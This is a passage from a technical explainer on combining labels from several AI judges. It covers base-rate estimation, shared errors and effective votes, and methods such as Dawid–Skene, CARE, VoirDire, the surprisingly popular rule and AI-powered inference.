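
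Using the most likely true value of each reply does not solve the problem. The table shows how often each vote occurs and what it implies once the base rate is taken into account:

| Judges who say "harmful" | Share of replies | Chance the reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 88% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 31% |
| 1 | 35.5% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 46.2% | 0.2% |

A reply is more likely than not to be harmful only when the vote for harm is unanimous, so giving each reply its most likely label yields a harm rate of 5.8%. This is too low, because it counts all replies with two votes for harm as harmless, although nearly a third of them are harmful. Dropping those uncertain replies would not fix this, since only 7% of the remaining replies are harmful.

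The solution is to average the probabilities instead of rounding each one to a yes or no. Multiplying each share in the table by its probability and adding the results gives 10%, the true rate. Dawid–Skene computes this average in every round to update the base rate, so a team can read the estimate from the fitted model. The method has to estimate the base rate because assuming that harmful and harmless replies are equally common, as MACE does, would raise the average probability to 24% with the same judges.

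Passonneau and Carpenter found that the choice of method matters with real labels. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers, who chose which dictionary sense of a word the sentence used. For the verb "add", the fitted model estimated that 51% of the sentences used the most common sense, a much lower share than majority votes or trained labellers gave. They had no independent record of the true senses, so the comparison can't show which figure was right.

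The accuracy of an estimate from the fitted model depends on how well the model's assumptions hold, and the estimate's confidence interval should reflect uncertainty about the labellers' accuracies. One way to get such an interval is to draw many random samples of the items with replacement, rerun the whole procedure on each, and see how much the estimated rate varies. This does not test the model's assumptions. If a team can afford trusted labels for a random sample of items, it can treat the consensus as a single labeller and correct its average with prediction-powered inference, which does not require the labellers to be independent.

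## Errors that labellers share

Pooling labels removes the mistakes that labellers make separately, but not the ones they make together. Suppose several AI judges mark essays out of 100. Each mark misses the essay's true quality by the sum of two errors. One is shared by all the judges and has a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because they all overrate long essays. The other is the judge's own, with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add up to 9 + 16, or 25, so a single judge is typically off by 5 points. With $n$ judges,

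$$\text{variance of the average mark's error} = 9 + \frac{16}{n}$$

Nine judges bring the typical error down to 3.3 points, and a thousand bring it down to 3.0, where it stays.

Nor does averaging over many essays remove the shared error if most of them are long.

### When two weak labellers make the same mistakes

Shared errors can also make a consensus method trust the wrong labellers. In the previous section's example, labeller A was right 90% of the time, and B and C were each right 60% of the time. These accuracies could be worked out from the average products of the labellers' scores (0.16 for A with either B or C, 0.04 for B with C) because the labellers erred independently.

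Now suppose that B and C are as accurate as before but tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty guide. They agree on 75% of items instead of 52%, so their product rises from 0.04 to 0.5. A's products with them do not change. The same calculation now gives

$$J_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.5}} = 0.23, \qquad J_B = J_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.5}{0.16}} = 0.71$$

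The method therefore estimates that B and C are each 85% accurate and that A is 61% accurate. In a vote weighted by these estimates, B and C outvote A whenever they agree with each other. When they outvote A, the weighted vote gives their answer a probability of about 96%, but that answer is right only 16% of the time. Over all items, the weighted vote is right 70% of the time, far less often than A alone.

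Collecting more labels would not reveal the mistake, because three independent labellers with accuracies of 61%, 85% and 85% would produce exactly the same mix of votes.

### The effective number of votes

In the essay example, the shared error accounts for 9/25, or 0.36, of each judge's variance, and this share is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. Dividing one judge's variance by the variance of the average shows how many independent judges would do as well as the panel. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, this effective number of votes is

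$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.36, nine judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes nine AI judges are worth. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. A judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average.

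Kohli repeated the test on two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. The comparison with the best judge slightly favours that judge, because Kohli identified it from the same labels. A team without trusted labels would not know which judge to pick.

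Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, below the majority vote, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across the four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges reached 94.1% on RewardBench but fell to 86.2% on AlphaNLI, 2.5 points below the majority vote. Dropping a judge raised the panel's MNLI accuracy in six of nine cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the panel to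 the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

Mixing model families did little to make the judges' errors more independent in this study. Errors were only slightly more similar within families than between them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

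A panel can be useful even if its effective number of independent votes is low. The *SynthAVE* panel had an effective number of only about 2.6, yet it was more accurate than any of its members.

### How far the human majority limits the result

On an ambiguous item, nine judges may all choose a reasonable label that most people did not, and the study counts this as nine shared errors. This is especially likely with the MNLI items, which are in ChaosNLI because the original labellers disagreed about them.

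All nine judges on the panel got 51 items wrong, but many of these items seem to have had no clear right answer. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of the 51 no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

Ambiguity alone also creates correlation. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item and found them to be worth 5.8 votes. The draws were independent, so the whole shortfall from ten came from differences between items. The prediction of 94% for an independent panel is probably too high because it represented these differences with only three levels of difficulty. Using ten levels explained 13.5% of the 22-point gap, compared with 6.8% for three.

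But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

RewardBench has fixed answers, which avoids ambiguity, but its reference labels can still be wrong. Suppose nine judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong. Nearly every judge will appear to be wrong on those items. The measured correlation between the judges' errors will be 0.45, and the panel will appear to be worth 2.0 independent votes instead of nine, which is almost exactly what Kohli found on RewardBench.

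But wrong labels would not make an independent panel score lower than its best member, and the real panel scored 2.8 points lower. The evidence that AI judges share many errors is therefore strong, but the figure of 2.18 depends heavily on the reference. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may share more or fewer errors.

### Why agreement cannot show what is being measured

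Adding a fourth labeller to the earlier example would show that some labellers share errors, but not which ones. Suppose the fourth, D, is as accurate as A and errs independently of everyone else. The calculation then estimates A's accuracy at 90% if it uses the labels of B and D, but 61% if it uses those of B and C. These estimates conflict, so the labellers cannot all be independent. Two explanations fit the labels exactly. Either A and D are accurate and B and C share their mistakes, or B and C are accurate and A and D share theirs.

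Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a general version of this result for judges who give scores. In their model, each item has a quality $q$ and a nuisance feature $c$, such as length, that should not affect the score. The list of all the judges' scores for the item is

$$x = u\,q + v\,c$$

Here $u$ lists how strongly each judge responds to quality, and $v$ how strongly each responds to the nuisance feature. The two patterns are unrelated and equally strong, and $q$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. For any angle $\theta$, define

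$$q' = q\cos\theta + c\sin\theta, \qquad c' = c\cos\theta - q\sin\theta$$

and mix $u$ and $v$ in the same way to get $u'$ and $v'$. Multiplying out shows that $u'q' + v'c'$ equals $uq + vc$, so every score stays the same. The new $q'$ and $c'$ are also independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Nothing in the scores can show whether "quality" is $q$ or $q'$, which may be mostly length. The pattern $u$ is therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited scores.

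The proof depends on the two signals being equally strong and normally distributed. If length moved the scores more than quality did, unlimited data would reveal two separate patterns, one strong and one weak. A team still could not tell from the data which pattern was quality, and it needs to know that before it can choose weights.

A method that aims for agreement between judges does not solve the problem of errors they share. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to move each judge's ratings of ten models towards the judges' average. This reduced the spread between judges by up to 63% and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. It helped because many of the biases differed between judges. For example, some overrated their own answers while others underrated theirs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce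 a bias shared by most judges.

### Assuming that quality is the strongest signal

One way to break the tie is to assume that quality causes more of the correlation between judges' scores than any other factor does. CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues that combined AI judges with programs, makes this assumption.

CARE first finds which judges' scores are still related after accounting for all the other judges. It splits these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It then treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A second version, for yes/no labels and preferences, uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then compares the groups much as the agreement method compares three labellers.

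On six scoring tasks, the average error of CARE's first version was 12.75% lower than majority vote's, and the largest reduction was 26.8%. CARE can also resist tricks that fool many judges at once. When wrong answers contained the phrase "Thought process:", majority vote accepted 67% of them and the second version accepted none. The second version still accepted 37% of wrong answers containing the word "Solution", compared with 56% for majority vote.

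On SHP, a set of preferences taken from Reddit, the first version was right 54.3% of the time, majority vote 62.6%, and the second version 69.5%. A team without trusted labels would not know which version to use, and could pick the one that does worse than majority vote. In Shin and Sala's later tests, both versions did worse than majority vote on two of six yes/no and preference datasets.

CARE's assumption fails when judges respond more strongly to a shared bias than to quality. If the strongest factor is length, CARE will give the most weight to the judges who are most biased towards it. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues suggest either using a few human ratings to identify the quality factor or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option assumes that quality affects judges more evenly than bias does, but a preference for long answers may be just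 as widespread as the ability to recognise good ones.

### Changing the style on purpose

VoirDire, Shin and Sala's own method, gets new information by experiment. It works in four steps:

1. Rewrite some items so that their style changes but their quality does not, for example by adding formatting, cutting repetition or swapping the order of two answers.
2. Have the same judges score both versions, and subtract one set of scores from the other. Quality is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving the effect of style and some noise.
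3. Find the patterns in which the judges' scores move together after a rewrite, and shrink those patterns in all the scores.
4. Choose weights $w$ for the judges that make the following ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the combined score across items}}{\text{average squared change in the combined score after a rewrite} + \rho\,\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The last term discourages extreme weights, and the team sets its size, $\rho$. In the four-labeller example, if a rewrite changed the labels of B and C but not those of A and D, it would show that B and C were responding to style.

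Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models, using 32 pairs of original and rewritten items for each kind of rewrite. It outperformed every other method on 11 of the datasets. On Yelp reviews, its average error in predicting a reviewer's star rating was 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for CARE. Its accuracy was 64.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 59.6% and 60.5% for the best alternative. Averaged over the datasets, VoirDire reduced the error on scoring tasks by 7.4% and raised accuracy on the others by 2.2 points. These panels were weak, so stronger judges may gain less.

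VoirDire can create and score the rewrites without trusted labels, but Shin and Sala used trusted labels for tuning in their tests. They set aside 10% of the items in scoring tasks and 15% in the others as a labelled validation set, which they used to choose 12 to 53 kinds of rewrite per dataset and the strength of the correction. For Chatbot Arena, this set held roughly 750 labelled comparisons. The gains therefore come from the rewrites and the trusted labels together.

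Another experiment, which used no quality labels, measured how much the combined score changed when a rewrite added emojis and formatting to an answer. The average change, on a ten-point scale, was 0.30 points with VoirDire, 0.42 with CARE and 0.92 with majority vote. After calibration on formatting alone, VoirDire still kept at least 91% of its benefit against answers with added references. These tests measure whether scores are stable, not whether the scores are accurate, so a method that gave every answer the same score would do perfectly on them.

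VoirDire's weak point is its assumption that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged. If cutting repetition also makes an answer clearer, good judges will raise its score, and VoirDire will count the increase as bias. Another limit is that a team can test only for biases it has thought of. If all the judges believe the same false claim, changing the style of an answer will not reveal the error.

### Asking labellers to predict each other

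People can also provide new information by predicting how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say yes and people predicted on average that 80% would, then "no" is chosen as the answer because it got 40% of the votes rather than the predicted 20%.

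Prelec and colleagues explain why this works with two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people would say yes. In a world where it was, 90% would. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote of 60% is below the prediction, so "yes" is less popular than expected. The prediction adds an estimate of how popular the wrong answer would be anyway, which the votes alone don't provide.

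Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where the predictions were mostly close to an even split. The art questions show how a shared assumption can bias a majority vote. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each person had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted it many times.

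The guarantee holds for ideal respondents who reason correctly from the available evidence. If that evidence is misleading, or nobody on the panel knows the answer, the rule can still produce a wrong answer. A rater who wants a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting few votes for it.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapt the rule to language models. They calculate predictions from the models' past answers rather than asking for them, using how often one model gave each answer when another gave a particular one. They prove that, in their setting, the right answer's expected lead is smaller under the original rule than under majority vote.

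For example, suppose nine independent models are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, and six say yes to one of them. When one model says yes, another does so 58% of the time, so the predicted number of yes votes is 6 × 0.58 + 3 × 0.42, or 4.74. The six yes votes exceed an even split by 1.5 but exceed the prediction by only 1.26, so subtracting the prediction removes part of the signal.

Ai and colleagues therefore propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, a counterfactual variant that amplifies the predictions' bias in a controlled way. In Shin and Sala's tests, it beat majority vote on three of six yes/no and preference datasets, tied on two and lost on one. It was slightly worse on all six scoring datasets.

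Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the original rule exploits, which is hard to reconcile with Kohli's results. Their main proofs also assume conditional independence, although they extend the results to a more general setting. A deeper difference from the human version is that people's predictions add new information, whereas predictions calculated from past answers contain only what was already in the labels. Calculated predictions can help, under suitable assumptions, to estimate which models are accurate, but they cannot be used to distinguish quality from a shared bias when both fit the labels.

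### Using trusted labels to weight several judges

Trusted labels can reveal shared errors directly, because they show what the judges should have said. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used them to study a bias that AI judges share, a tendency to accept what they should reject. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked all the feedback from six of the models.

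Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall agreement with the experts was high even though most judges accepted most of the invalid feedback. If 14 judges with a specificity of 25% erred independently, all of them would miss a given piece of invalid feedback 1.8% of the time. About a quarter of the invalid feedback actually got past every judge, and no voting rule can catch those cases.

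Majority vote had a specificity of 19.2%. Jain and colleagues instead used a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised specificity to 30.9% while keeping sensitivity at 95.5%. Across the six models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8. Finding the best threshold required the human labels.

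They also developed a regression that estimates the judges' error rates and the models' true rates together. It applies the misclassification formula to every combination of model and judge, which gives 196 measured rates for 42 unknowns: each model's true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The regression searches for values that reproduce the measured rates while staying close to the values known from human labels.

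The human labels are essential, even though there are far more measured rates than unknowns. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% gives a measured rate of 0.75 + 0.21θ for a model with true rate θ. If every model's true rate were four percentage points higher, a judge with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 25.8% would give the same measured rates. The other judges' error rates could shift in the same way, so we cannot tell from the measured rates alone how good the models are.

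Without any human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it did about as well as the minority veto, and with labels for five, its error averaged 1.2 points. The 15.8 and 1.2 are not fully comparable, because the first is the largest of six errors and the second is an average of six errors, each from a test on the one model left without labels.

The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was badly wrong in the earlier biology example. Human labelling took a lot of work, about 200 hours for the feedback from five of the six models.

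AI-Powered Inference avoids that assumption by taking trusted labels from the data being studied. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, designed it for regressions that use AI labels as an explanatory variable, such as the tone of news about a company. For a simple average and a random trusted set, it extends weighted prediction-powered inference to several labellers:

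$$\hat\theta = \text{average trusted label} + \sum_m \lambda_m\,(\text{average label from } m \text{, all items} - \text{average label from } m \text{, trusted set})$$

Each labeller $m$ is one combination of a model and a prompt. As with a single judge, each labeller's bias cancels inside the brackets, including any bias that all the labellers share, and the weights affect only the precision of the estimate.

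The procedure has two stages. People first label a small random sample, which a program uses to estimate the weights and to find where the AI labels are least reliable. People then label more of the kinds of items on which the AI labels are least reliable. The estimate gives each trusted label a weight that offsets its higher or lower chance of selection.

Duan and Pelger tested the method on whether the tone of a company's news predicts its share return the next month. They used 259,970 headlines and 12 labellers (four OpenAI models with three prompts each). Without correction, the estimated effect ranged from 0.083 to 0.226 depending on the labeller. Human labels for about 5% of the data gave 0.561 on their own, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 1.149. The combined method gave 0.312, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.614, about half as wide. That interval contains all 12 uncorrected estimates,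 so this test does not prove any of them wrong.

In simulations where the true answer was known, intervals from uncorrected AI labels contained it at most 1.6% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time in two of three set-ups. In the third, where the AI labels were accurate on typical items but very wrong on extreme ones, the figure was 88%, because the first sample was too small to show where the errors were. However, giving every labeller the same weight and choosing the trusted items at random produced intervals about three times as wide as those from the trusted labels alone.

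Shared errors can still weaken the method, which uses disagreement between the labellers to decide where human labels are most needed. Labellers who share an error agree with each other, so the items they get wrong are less likely to get a human label. These items still have some chance of getting one, so the estimate stays unbiased, but it is less precise than if more human labels had gone to them.

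The more serious risk comes from using a strong AI model instead of people to supply the trusted labels. All the models may have been trained on later news about the companies, which could affect how they rate the earlier headlines. Duan and Pelger call such shared biases the uncorrectable case.
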